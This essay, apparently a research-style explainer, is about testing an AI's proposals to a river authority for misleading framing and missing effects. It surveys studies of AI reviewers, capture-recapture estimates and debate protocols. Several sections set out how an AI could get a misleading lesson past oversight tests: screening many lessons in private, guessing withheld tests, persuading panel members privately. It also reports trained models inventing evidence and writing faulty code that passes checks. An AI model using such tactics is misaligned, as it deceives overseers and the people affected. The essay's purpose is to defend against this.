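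Past records may be a better guide than intuition. The authority could look at 40 earlier water projects and count how many did serious harm that the approval documents never mentioned. If six did, 15% is a sensible starting estimate for the chance that this plan will too, provided the earlier projects were reasonably similar. Slovic and colleagues report that engineers didn't usually calculate a probability of failure for a new dam, even though about one in 300 failed when its reservoir first filled.

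### Starting from the raw data

A summary can't be a good guide to what it leaves out. A searcher should instead begin with the release schedule, the measurements and the river model, before reading the AI's briefing:

1. List everything that differs between the current schedule and the AI's plan, such as the river's level in May or the amount of water soaking into its bed.
2. For each difference, ask what it changes next, and keep going until the effects become too small to matter.
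3. Check whether the briefing covers each effect on the list.

When there is less water in the riverbed, well levels fall and the clay dries out, which makes the ground sink and walls crack. A river model that stops at the water's edge will cover only the first step or two, so a geologist has to work out the rest. If no one has measured the height of the ground, the search should at least show that this measurement is missing.

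The third step turns the vague question "Is anything missing?" into many narrow ones, such as "Does the briefing say what happens to the wells?" Recent experiments with AI reviewers suggest this makes a large difference.

### Can AI systems notice what is missing?

AI could do much of this searching, but language models have been much worse at spotting omissions than additions. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models poems, sequences of numbers and code changes, each with a copy that had about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The best model averaged 71.2% on a score that penalizes both missed lines and wrong answers, whereas an ordinary file-comparison program would have found every missing line.

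The researchers also tried inserting stray lines instead of removing lines. Three models scored nearly 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code when finding the insertions, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% when they had to find omissions. Fu and colleagues suspect that the drop comes from attention, the mechanism a language model uses to look up relevant parts of a text, because a gap contains nothing to look up. When they put a placeholder wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. Nobody could add a placeholder for the sinking ground without already knowing that it was missing.

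Those models are now old, and finding lines missing from a copy is easier than finding facts missing from a summary. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested something closer to the river panel's problem. They took notes summarizing medical consultations and made flawed copies that either left out a fact or added or altered one. AI judges read the notes alongside transcripts of the consultations.

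The researchers tried eight versions of the judge, which differed in what they checked, how they answered and how many times they judged each note. When the flawed note contained added or altered facts, the judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at rating it below the correct one, where 0.5 is chance. When it omitted facts, they scored between 0.50 and 0.63. When a judge was given only one note, as it would be in practice, none of the eight could usefully tell notes with omissions from complete ones. Neither rewording the instructions nor optimizing them with another program solved this.

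Breaking up the task worked better. The judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note.

| Method | Notes with omissions it flagged | Complete notes it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges that gave a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the facts, then check each one separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check the facts in a single step | 36.9% | 6.2% |

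Even the most sensitive method missed well over half of the flawed notes. The eight basic judges had no extra time to reason. When the researchers repeated two versions with a model from another family, one did better on single notes, flagging about 20% of those with omissions and wrongly flagging fewer than 4% of complete ones. The newest models may do better still. Fox and colleagues also cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients, in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The tasks were different, but people may not be especially bad at noticing omissions when they have the source in front of them.

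Both of the better methods failed when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note. The AI's briefing is similar because it still counts the water that refills the wells in the total for wasted release. An AI reviewer that checks whether the briefing accounts for all the water will find that it does. The reviewer should also be asked to check for effects, such as falling wells.

AI systems also have trouble writing complete lists. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) found that models were much better at deciding whether an item belonged on a list than at producing the whole list. As reviewers, the models caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. A list of considerations could therefore shrink each time an AI reviews it, because the AI removes doubtful entries and adds few new ones. The river authority can avoid this by letting AI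 reviewers propose additions and leaving deletions to people.

Giving a model time to reason almost closed the gap when a short rule defined the list, such as "words with more than eight letters". It didn't reliably help when models had to write tests for computer programs, where no such rule was available. No short rule defines what matters about a reservoir either. An AI may still add useful items to the list, but if it finds no more, the authority shouldn't conclude that the list is complete.

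### Estimating how much nobody has found

The authority eventually has to decide whether to stop looking. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many animals live in a forest. They catch some, mark and release them, then later catch some more. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the population. This method is called *capture-recapture*, and software engineers have used it to estimate how many defects their reviewers have missed.

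Suppose two reviewers separately list the considerations that matter for the reservoir plan. The first lists 12 and the second lists 10, with 6 on both lists:

| | On the second list | Not on the second list |
|---|---|---|
| On the first list | 6 | 6 |
| Not on the first list | 4 | ? |

The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12 considerations. If she found half of everything, the total is twice the length of her own list:

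12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they have listed 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 considerations, so about four are still missing. This estimate assumes that the lists are independent, meaning the second reviewer is no more likely to think of something because the first one did.

Now suppose both reviewers took the AI's lesson first. They still list 12 and 10 considerations, but because they learned to look for the same things, 9 are on both lists:

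12 × 10 / 9 ≈ 13.3

The reviewers have listed 13 considerations, so the search looks almost finished. If there are 20, they have found only 65% of them. They should therefore write their lists before they meet the AI or each other.

Even if reviewers have never met, their lists will overlap too much when some considerations are more obvious than others. Suppose each reviewer has a 90% chance of noticing each of ten obvious considerations and a 10% chance of noticing each of ten obscure ones. On average, each lists 10, and 8.2 are on both lists. The estimate is about 12, although the true total is 20. A consideration that neither reviewer could have thought of doesn't affect the estimate. If nobody involved knows that clay compacts, the estimate of four missing considerations won't include the sinking ground.

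Specialists from different fields cause the opposite error, an overestimate. If a lawyer and a geologist list 12 and 10 considerations with only 3 in common, the formula gives 40, but the overlap may be small because they were looking for different things. Different backgrounds help reviewers find more considerations but make the estimated total unreliable, so the authority could use several reviewers from each field and make a separate estimate for each.

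### How well the estimates worked for software

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2001), Briand, El-Emam and colleagues tested these methods on eight documents whose defects were known. Six to eight NASA software professionals had inspected each document, which contained 15 to 29 defects. The researchers combined the inspectors into teams of different sizes and compared each team's estimate with the true number.

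The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no method met the researchers' standard, which was to be typically within 20% of the truth without occasional wild errors. They recommend a method called the jackknife, which gives most weight to defects that only one inspector found. In its simplest form, the estimate for *k* reviewers is

number found + (number found by only one reviewer) × (*k* − 1) / *k*

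If four reviewers of the reservoir plan found 18 considerations, 8 of which were on only one list, the jackknife estimate of the total would be 18 + 8 × 3/4 = 24. In the NASA data, the jackknife's median error was still −27% with three inspectors. The median error was small with four or five, but individual estimates varied a lot.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also attribute underestimation to assumptions that software work doesn't fully meet. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues surveyed the field and found that most evaluations recommend the jackknife, but that engineers still needed experience using such estimates in real projects.

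A biased estimate can still lead to the right decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, give the example of a company that reinspects a document if the first inspection found less than 57% of the defects. If inspectors found 20 of 30 defects but the estimated total is 24, the company will think they found 83% instead of 67%. Both figures are above 57%, so the company rightly doesn't reinspect. In their simulations, a version of the two-reviewer formula adjusted for small numbers led to better decisions than never reinspecting.

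Underestimating the number of missing considerations is the worse error for the river authority, because it would end the search early. If the estimate suggests that many are missing, the authority should keep looking, unless the reviewers' lists overlap little because their specialties differ. The authority should put less trust in an estimate that the list is nearly complete.

Considerations are also harder to count than software defects. One person might count "wells" and "farmers' water supply" as one item and another might count them as two, which changes both the overlap and the total. To merge the lists, the authority needs someone who hasn't taken the AI's lesson, applies a fixed rule, and preferably doesn't know which reviewer wrote what.

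Planting omissions can also test the search itself, much as some software engineers have planted defects to see how many their testers catch. Before the search begins, someone removes five known considerations from the material the reviewers will read. If the reviewers notice only two, they have probably missed many real omissions as well. Finding all five is weaker evidence that the search was thorough, because planted defects can be much easier to find than natural ones, as Briand and colleagues note.

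## How could a capable teacher pass the tests and still mislead?

Each of the four tests relies on something the teacher hasn't influenced or prepared for, such as an independent vocabulary or an unexpected question. If the teacher has influenced or prepared for it, a misleading lesson can pass. It can also pass by chance, and this is more likely if the teacher can make many attempts in private.

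### What each test takes for granted

Judging the plan in other vocabularies helps only if those vocabularies don't have the same gap as the teacher's. The teacher may even have caused the gap in the others. If the river authority has consulted the same AI for ten years, its younger hydrologists may have learned the term "wasted release" as students and may not see it as anyone's choice.

It is hard to tell how much AI systems have already shaped people's thinking. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for such influence on the forecasting website Metaculus, in 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what AI models would have predicted, but their general movement towards the right answers explained this. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. These forecasters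 were also much more accurate than the models, so they had less reason to copy an AI than people who are learning about reservoirs for the first time.

A counter-teacher has to detect what the first teacher got wrong and have a reason to point it out. It may miss the error if both systems learned from much the same text and both treat seepage as a loss. It may lack a reason to point it out if the same company profits from both systems.

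Learners' objections are useful only if the teacher has to address their substance. An AI that expects a question about wells can promise that the authority will measure them every month. The promise may be true, and the well owner may stop asking, but monthly measurements won't refill the wells. The recorder's check would catch this answer because the promise would still be true if the wells ran dry. A confident prediction that wet years will refill the wells would pass that check, so someone would have to test the prediction itself.

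The search for omissions fails when the missing consideration lies outside every reviewer's experience, which is most likely when the plan is really new.

### Trying a hundred lessons in private

Suppose a misleading lesson passes a known test only 2% of the time. A teacher with one attempt will almost certainly fail. But if it can privately try 100 independent lessons on a copy of the test, the chance that at least one passes is

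1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

With 35 lessons the chance is already about even. The panel sees only the lesson the teacher submits, and can't tell whether it passed on the first attempt or the hundredth. If an honest lesson about a good plan passes 80% of the time, a pass would normally be strong evidence of honesty, but it is no evidence when the teacher screens 100 lessons.

The calculation assumes the lessons are independent. If the 100 lessons are ten versions each of ten ideas, and all versions of an idea pass or fail together, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

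Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested a similar kind of selection on people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, AI models argued for political positions. In some conversations, the model generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With two openly available models, this selection shifted opinions by an extra 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. With commercial models, the extra shift averaged only 0.63 points. The researchers suggest that these models' replies were too similar to leave much to choose from, which is what one would expect when candidates aren't independent.

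### Why nobody has to intend it

Training can select misleading lessons in the same way without anyone wanting to mislead. Suppose 1% of the AI's lessons call seepage "waste", and panels approve plans 90% of the time after these lessons and 60% of the time after others. If each round of training makes lessons more common in proportion to their approvals, the odds of a "waste" lesson grow by a factor of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 per round. After 12 rounds, 57% of lessons would use the word. The AI doesn't need to know why the word raises approval, and the developer may only have wanted clearer lessons.

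Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found this effect in real training. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages, rewarding answers that a stand-in for human judges rated convincing. Its accuracy barely improved, but people given three minutes per answer approved 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0% before this training. It had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence. Another model, trained to write programs that passed two simple checks, learned to write faulty programs that also passed the checks people devised themselves. Its code contained fewer of the common mistakes people look for and was harder to read.

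Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It almost perfectly identified a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on their own model. The models were small and are now old, but the result suggests that looking for bad intentions may not catch a misleading teacher.

A more recent experiment, reported in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), shows how hard it is to train models not to mislead. Models played the prosecutor in historical London trials, with another AI as the juror. Their only substantial reward was for making the juror more confident of guilt, and nobody told them to deceive. Against a sceptical juror, one model went from inventing about one piece of evidence per case to more than six. The models often failed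 to recognize their own inventions as false, and got worse at recognizing them as training went on. Extra training made them nearly perfect at recognizing inventions but barely reduced their use of misleading tactics.

Penalizing those tactics worked better and cut them by more than half. Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics, such as pressing the juror to change its belief, while distortion was harder to remove. The AI that assigned the penalties also counted the tactics afterwards, so the models may partly have learned to use tactics it doesn't recognize. The river authority would face the same problem if it punished only false statements, because training would favour lessons that mislead with true ones.

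### One public lesson or nine private ones

A teacher can persuade a panel more easily if it can speak to each member alone. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's broker, for example, could win over both the saver and the optimist only in private. A public story can even backfire. If the saver starts by thinking that 25% of funds are good, instead of 20%, he will buy without any persuasion. But to win over the optimist, the broker has to say that high returns are common even among bad funds. The saver believes this too, which lowers his estimate of the chance that the fund is good from 50% to 45%, and he no longer buys.

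This protection requires listeners who differ in both their starting beliefs and how they read the evidence. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that if listeners share either one, a broker who can persuade each of them privately can also persuade them all with one public story. A farmer and a hydrologist who both learned to read the well records from the AI would therefore offer little protection, even if they had different hopes for the plan.

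A public lesson can also contain several stories, so that each listener finds one that suits her. *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) describes a financial adviser who doesn't know whether his clients have seen the stock market do well or badly. He tells all of them that gains lead to more gains, and also that losses lead to a recovery. Clients who already think the market is 70% likely to rise adopt whichever story better fits what they have seen, and they become certain that it will rise, whether they saw gains or losses.

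An AI could similarly tell the whole valley that falling wells show the current schedule has failed, and that steady wells show there is water to spare. Since the farmers have seen different wells, every farmer would then have a reason to approve the plan. By contrast, Schwartzstein and Sunderam's broker gains nothing from publishing several stories, because his two listeners have seen the same returns.

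This has limits. If Aina's clients think a rise is only 30% likely, the same two stories make them certain that the market will fall, and even the best stories can't make all of them confident of a rise. But in Aina's model, when there are two possible outcomes and two possible observations, a persuader can lead people who start at even odds to any belief. A panel that is new to reservoirs may well start near even odds.

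The authority can make matters worse by demanding a single interpretation before anyone sees the evidence, as Ispano (2023) shows in *The perils of a coherent narrative*. Suppose a plan has a 40% chance of being good, and a trial at a smaller dam gives the right answer 80% of the time. The panel knows how often each result occurs but relies on the AI to explain what each one means. If the AI can wait for the result before interpreting it, the AI always presents it as favourable, so the panel always approves the plan and is right 40% of the time.

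If the AI has to commit in advance to what each trial result means, it gets the most approvals by claiming that the more common result, which is actually bad, is a good sign. To be consistent, it must then call the good result a bad sign. The panel approves after bad trials and rejects after good ones, so it is right only 20% of the time. A panel with any independent idea of what the trial measures would not be misled this way, so someone other than the AI should explain the measurements.

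Private lessons are especially useful to a teacher that needs only a majority. *Persuading part of an audience* (2019) describes a persuader who secretly divides listeners into those he needs to persuade and those he doesn't. Suppose the nine panel members think a plan has a 40% chance of being good, and each will approve it if she thinks the chance is at least 50%. The AI knows whether the plan is good. It picks five members at random and tells them the plan is good whether or not it is, but it tells the other four the truth.

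Nobody knows which group she is in. Out of 100 plans, a member hears "good" about all 40 good ones and, on average, about 33 of the 60 bad ones:

40 / (40 + 60 × 5/9) ≈ 0.55

A panel member who hears that a plan is good is therefore right to think it probably is, even if she knows about the scheme. But the AI tells five members that each plan is good, so the panel approves every plan, including the 60 bad ones. If the AI had to say the same thing to everyone, members would learn nothing from constant praise and would reject the plan.

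The scheme fails if members tell each other what they were taught, because four of them have heard that the bad plans are bad. *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* (2019) points out that models of private persuasion assume listeners don't share what they hear. Panel members should still record their own verdicts first, then exchange their lessons in full.

Experiments suggest that tailoring has mattered less in practice than in these models. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave the AI personal information about its listeners, persuasion rose by only 0.43 percentage points on average. But the AI could already respond to what the person said in every conversation. Conversations with two of the AI models shifted opinions by 2.9 and 3.6 points more than a written message did. This is still a reason to prefer a public lesson, with questions and answers that everyone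 can read. The participants were also discussing political issues, where they had their own views to rely on.

### What the defences leave open

The authority can choose its tests before it sees the plan, deposit them with a third party and keep them from the AI. This stops the teacher from screening lessons on an exact copy of the tests, and stops the authority from picking a test to get the result it wants. But the teacher can still guess what the tests will be. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 misleading lessons would pass. A teacher that couldn't predict the tests at all would have a 2% chance of picking one of them. If its guesses select all 20, along with a tenth of the 980 that would fail, it can pick at random from those 118 lessons and have a 17% chance of passing.

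Withheld tests also become less secret with use. If the developer trains the AI on verdicts that depend on these tests, the AI can learn what passes without ever seeing the tests. The authority needs some tests that nobody has used in training.

Drawing vocabularies at random makes guessing harder. A teacher that knows which three vocabularies the panel will use can design a lesson for exactly those three. If the authority draws three from a pool of 20, a lesson that misleads people in 14 of them has a 32% chance of getting through:

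14/20 × 13/19 × 12/18 ≈ 0.32

If the lesson works in 19 of the 20 vocabularies, the chance rises to 85%. Drawing vocabularies at random therefore forces the teacher to find a lesson that misleads in more of them, but it doesn't address a gap that all 20 share.

Using a counter-teacher from another developer guards against conflicts of interest better than against shared blind spots. Spiro compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro puts the typical correlation among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Those models are now old, but newer ones may be no more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among more accurate models and among those from the same developer, and *Great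 Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable.

These studies used questions with known answers, so they don't show whether models would choose the same misleading concepts. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. These results suggest that the river authority should investigate an objection even if only one model raises it. It should also include a human critic, whose mistakes are more likely to differ from the models'.

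Limiting resubmissions addresses the selection problem directly. If the teacher can submit only three lessons and has no other way to try them out, its chance of getting a misleading one through is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. AI companies already make private attempts at one test of human approval, Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people to choose between anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, and that the site let some companies withhold scores they didn't like. The paper recommends publishing every score and limiting each company to perhaps three private versions at a time.

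The authority could keep a public record of every lesson, including those that failed or that the developer withdrew. But the record would cover only submitted lessons, so a developer could still hire its own panel or use simulated people to screen lessons beforehand. A strict limit on submissions would also hurt an honest teacher whose first lesson was merely confusing.

### Could a superior teacher predict every test?

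A pessimist would say that all these defences assume a teacher of limited ability. A capable enough AI could predict how a farmer would describe the plan, what a counter-teacher would say and which answer would satisfy the well owner. It could then find a misleading lesson that passes nearly every test the authority might draw. On this view, adding tests only selects for more sophisticated ways of misleading people.

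Each added test removes some misleading lessons. If two tests each let through 2% of misleading lessons, and passing one makes a lesson no more likely to pass the other, only 0.04% pass both. A teacher who screens 100 misleading lessons then has about a 4% chance of finding one that passes both, and would need to screen about 5,000 to get back to the 87% chance that 100 lessons gave with one test. But if half of the lessons that pass one test also pass the other, screening 100 gives a 63% chance, so a second test that resembles the first adds little.

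Writing 5,000 lessons is easy for an AI, so the argument depends largely on whether it can judge them without testing them on people. If it needs panels of real people, the search is slow, expensive and hard to hide. The model that picked replies for Hackenburg and colleagues could predict people's reactions well enough to help, but only modestly. It was a 2025 model choosing among 12 to 20 replies, so its results are weak evidence of what a much more capable teacher could do.

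A teacher needs only one misleading lesson that works, so removing most of them may not be enough. The most useful constraints rule out a whole kind of error. For example, no selection of true variables can convince Burkovskaya and Starkov's sophisticated employee that an effect is the cause. Physical measurements can also limit what a teacher can misrepresent. A superior AI may predict exactly what a survey of the valley will find, but it cannot change the height of the ground by describing it differently. That leaves the teacher the option of proposing plans whose harm appears only after the measurements have ended.

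## What do the tests cost, and in what order should they be run?

No published study has reported the cost of running any of the four tests on an AI's plan. But researchers have reported what they spent on debates, expert panels and teaching, which gives a rough idea of the main expenses.

AI computation is probably the smallest expense. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a study of AI persuasion, a debate between a person and a language model took 15 minutes and used less than half a US cent of computation. Liu and colleagues paid their judges $4.50 for 15 minutes, about a thousand times the computation cost of that debate. The lessons for the river panel would be much longer, and the best models cost more to run, but people's time would probably still be the main expense.

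Finding people and preparing materials also take time and money. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) spent $1,973 on selecting participants whose beliefs about COVID-19 were clear enough for the study. Each debate took a judge about 11 minutes. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) spent five weeks on seven smaller experiments, collecting more than 2,300 judgments, before its main human study. Each experiment needed new questions, just as the river authority needs new learners for each vocabulary.

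Tests that use experts take more time. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, review 45 panels of experts who estimated uncertain quantities, including some concerning groundwater and dikes. Most of the studies took one to three person-months, part of which went into preparing questions with known answers to check each expert's reliability. Cooke and Goossens advise limiting sessions to half a day and note that experts tire after two hours. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, warns that the whole process can last months or years. These are the closest published figures, although writing a vocabulary is a different task.

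Learning a vocabulary may take longer than judging a plan in it. In the 2023 version of Schut and colleagues' chess study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, world-champion grandmasters studied AlphaZero's solutions to four puzzles per concept, yet in total they solved fewer than half of the new puzzles. Panel members won't have that level of expertise, so a few examples are unlikely to be enough for them either.

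The hours in the table are estimates based on these assumptions. Each of the nine panel members spends an hour and a half on lists of concerns, and two recorders spend half a day each comparing the lists. The counter-teacher prepares for a week and teaches the panel for two hours. Four specialists spend two days each searching for omissions, and someone spends two more days merging their lists. In the invariance test, four sets of nine learners spend four hours each.

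| Test | What it can catch | What it misses | Main cost | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' own objections | Concerns that the lesson renamed or pushed out | Anything nobody thought of | About 20 hours, mostly the panel's | Members write their first list before any teaching |
| Counter-teacher | Slanted categories, false causes, weak evidence | Errors the critic shares or has no reason to raise | About 60 hours, plus any measurements | The critic knows more than the panel, and the panel checks its claims |
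| Search for omissions | Missing effects and people nobody consulted | Harms outside every reviewer's experience | About 80 hours of specialists' time | Reviewers make their lists before meeting the AI |
| Invariance test | Verdicts that depend on one vocabulary | Gaps that all the vocabularies share | One to three person-months for the vocabularies, plus about 140 hours for 36 learners | The vocabularies are independent and can express the plan's merits |

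### How many people a comparison needs

Thirty-six learners are too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The rewritten speeches in Liu and colleagues' debates moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points. Suppose the authority wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between two vocabularies, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If about half of the learners approve the plan, the number it needs in each group is

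*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.086² ≈ 530

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Testing four vocabularies would take 2,120 people. Paying each of them for four hours at Liu and colleagues' rate of $18 an hour would cost about $150,000.

Liu and colleagues needed only 369 people because they slanted some debates towards one side and some towards the other. The difference between these two kinds of debate was twice 8.6 points, and doubling a difference cuts the number of people needed to a quarter, which here is about 130 per group. The river authority could similarly compare the two vocabularies it expects to differ most. This would show whether vocabulary affects the verdict, but not which of the two distorts it.

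With nine learners per vocabulary, the authority has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in approval from 85% to 15%. It would miss a fall from 75% to 25% more often than not. But much smaller effects can decide the outcome. If nine members vote independently, each with a 50% chance of approving, a majority approves half the time. If each member's chance rises to 58.6%, a majority approves 70% of the time. The panel could therefore be steered quite often without the change being detectable in its vote count.

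The authority can learn more from the members' reasons. If one member says her well will run dry, the authority can check that claim, however many people agree with her. If seven of the nine approve because the plan "wastes less water", it knows which concept to question. Reasons are still an incomplete guide, since most of Liu and colleagues' judges couldn't identify the manipulated side.

Confidence ratings may help too. In Carro and colleagues' study, 61.3% of all verdicts after a debate were right, compared with 74.0% among people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. The authority should ask for these ratings after the panel hears a critic, because consultancy raised confidence but not accuracy.

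### How little of a debate a judge has to read

Some theoretical results suggest that oversight could take very little human effort. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a yes-or-no question correctly whenever the honest side argues as well as it can. The bits can come from the facts of the case or from the debate, which may be enormously long.

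The method behind their main result is cross-examination. Suppose answering the question takes a computation of *s* simple steps, each of which combines two earlier values. One debater writes down the result of every step. The other points to a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. Reading which step it is takes log₂ *s* bits, and checking it takes three more, for its result and its two inputs:

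log₂ *s* + 3

For a million steps, this is about 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if debates of manageable length can settle a type of question, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the number of bits in the facts of the case. The judge can't do much better, because someone who reads *k* bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach at most 2ᵏ different bits. If all *n* bits matter, *k* must be at least log₂ *n*, or about 20 for a million bits.

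The measure leaves out the effort of learning a vocabulary because it assumes that the debaters and the judge already know the rule that turns facts into an answer. For the reservoir, that rule might be "approve the plan if it cuts wasted release by at least 15 million cubic metres". A judge could catch a mistake in the sum by reading a few dozen bits, but could read the entire debate without learning whether to count water that refills wells. The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how asking people about their values would change the effort required.

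A protocol from October 2026 drops the assumption of unlimited power. In Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, one debater divides a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The other can win at once by showing that the argument is too fragile, meaning that a few small errors could overturn it. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the process repeats. After *d* rounds, a person judges whatever claim is left. If the original claim is false, each run exposes this with a probability of at least

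1 / ρ*ᵈ*

where ρ measures how fragile the argument may be, as in prover-estimator debate. The critic doesn't need to know where the error is. When ρ is 4 and there are three rounds, each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, so 191 runs give a 95% chance. If each final judgment took 11 minutes, people would spend about 35 hours on them. Checking every claim would take far longer, since 99 subclaims at each of three levels make about 970,000 claims at the bottom.

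Li and colleagues call the protocol instance-optimal because, for any particular argument, no method that treats people only as a source of answers can work with substantially fewer human judgments. Like the cross-examination result, it requires everyone to agree at the start on the rule for combining subclaims into a conclusion. A dispute about what counts as waste is a dispute about that rule, so the river authority still has to run the slower tests.

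### An order for the river panel

The authority should start with whatever the AI's lesson would spoil, then run the cheaper tests before the expensive ones:

1. Panel members write down their concerns before any teaching.
2. After the AI's lesson, the panel hears one independent critique.
3. Specialists search for omissions.
4. The authority runs the full comparison of vocabularies if the stakes are high or the earlier steps disagree.

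The first step takes little effort and can't be done properly later. For the same reason, the specialists should write their first lists at this stage, and the hydrologists, farmers and lawyers should record the distinctions they would use. This takes each person an hour or two and lets the authority run the full comparison later if it chooses to.

The critique comes next because it may show early that the plan needs changing. A single critique gave Elasky and colleagues' judges nearly all the benefit of a longer debate. In the three pairings of models where debate helped, debate cut the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points without making them reject many more right ones. When the researchers gave one pairing a stronger judge, the benefit of debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. This suggests that critics are most useful to people who can't easily evaluate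 a proposal alone but can check what the critic tells them. The judges were AIs working on code and puzzles, so the river panel might gain less.

The search for omissions should come before the comparison of vocabularies, because no new description of the plan will mention the sinking ground until someone has found it. If the authority taught four vocabularies first and a geologist then discovered the problem, it would have to pay for the comparison again.

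The comparison comes last because it costs the most and often won't be needed. Colson and Cooke (2018) similarly say in *Expert Elicitation* that measuring uncertainty with an expert panel may not be worthwhile if it would hardly change the decision. If the search shows that the plan would ruin half the wells and nobody can fix this, the authority can reject the plan without asking how farmers would describe it. But if the plan survives the search and could still do permanent damage, the comparison is probably worth the money.

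With this order, a teacher that learns to pass the earlier tests may never face the full comparison. The authority could therefore give each plan a one-in-ten chance of receiving the full comparison even when the earlier tests agree. Over 20 plans, there is an 88% chance that at least one would be selected this way. The AI shouldn't know in advance which plans will be selected.

### What to do when the tests disagree

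Suppose the panel still approves the plan after hearing the critic, but most learners with the farmers' vocabulary reject it. Requiring every test to favour a plan would look cautious, but it would block many good plans. Suppose that 60 of 100 plans are good, that a good plan passes each test 80% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time, and that the results are independent. The two rules below would then approve:

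- all four tests must pass: 25 good plans and 1 bad one
- at least three must pass: 49 good plans and 7 bad ones

The stricter rule blocks about 25 more good plans to stop 6 more bad ones. On these invented numbers, the rule is worth using only if a bad plan does more than four times as much harm as a good plan does good. A failed dam might do that much harm, but a slightly worse irrigation schedule wouldn't.

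Counting passes also ignores why a plan failed. If a geologist confirms that the ground under a hospital will sink, three favourable results don't outweigh that. The authority should first ask what the disagreement is about, because that affects which response makes sense.

Delay is useful when a particular measurement could settle the disagreement. If the critic and the AI disagree about how much water reaches the wells, a season of measurements may be enough. The authority should set a deadline and say beforehand which result would lead to approval. But if a drought comes during the delay, the town goes without the extra 12%. If the disagreement is about whether the authority owes the well owners anything, more measurements won't resolve it. Whoever answers to the public for the river has to decide that, unless a revised plan avoids the question.

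Trying a smaller, reversible version of the plan is often better than waiting, because it gives some of the benefit and produces evidence. The authority could change the releases for one season and return to the old schedule if the wells fall below an agreed level. This works only if any harms appear quickly and the authority can undo them. The ground, for example, may keep sinking after the trial ends, and it won't rise again. A trial that stops early enough to be safe may also stop too early to show what the full plan would do.

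Rejection makes most sense when the possible harm is serious and permanent, and neither measurements nor a trial could reveal it in time. Even then, the authority should record what evidence would change its mind, so that it can reconsider the plan later. It should also estimate the harm from refusing, such as how much water the town will lack in the next drought, because people notice the damage from a bad plan more readily than the loss of a good one.

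The authority should write these rules down before it sees any results. Otherwise, officials who want the water can use an unfavourable result to argue for a trial, and opponents can use a favourable one to argue for delay. Cooke and Goossens similarly recommend that everyone involved in an expert panel agree on the method in advance, and that anyone who then rejects the outcome be required to show what was wrong with the method.
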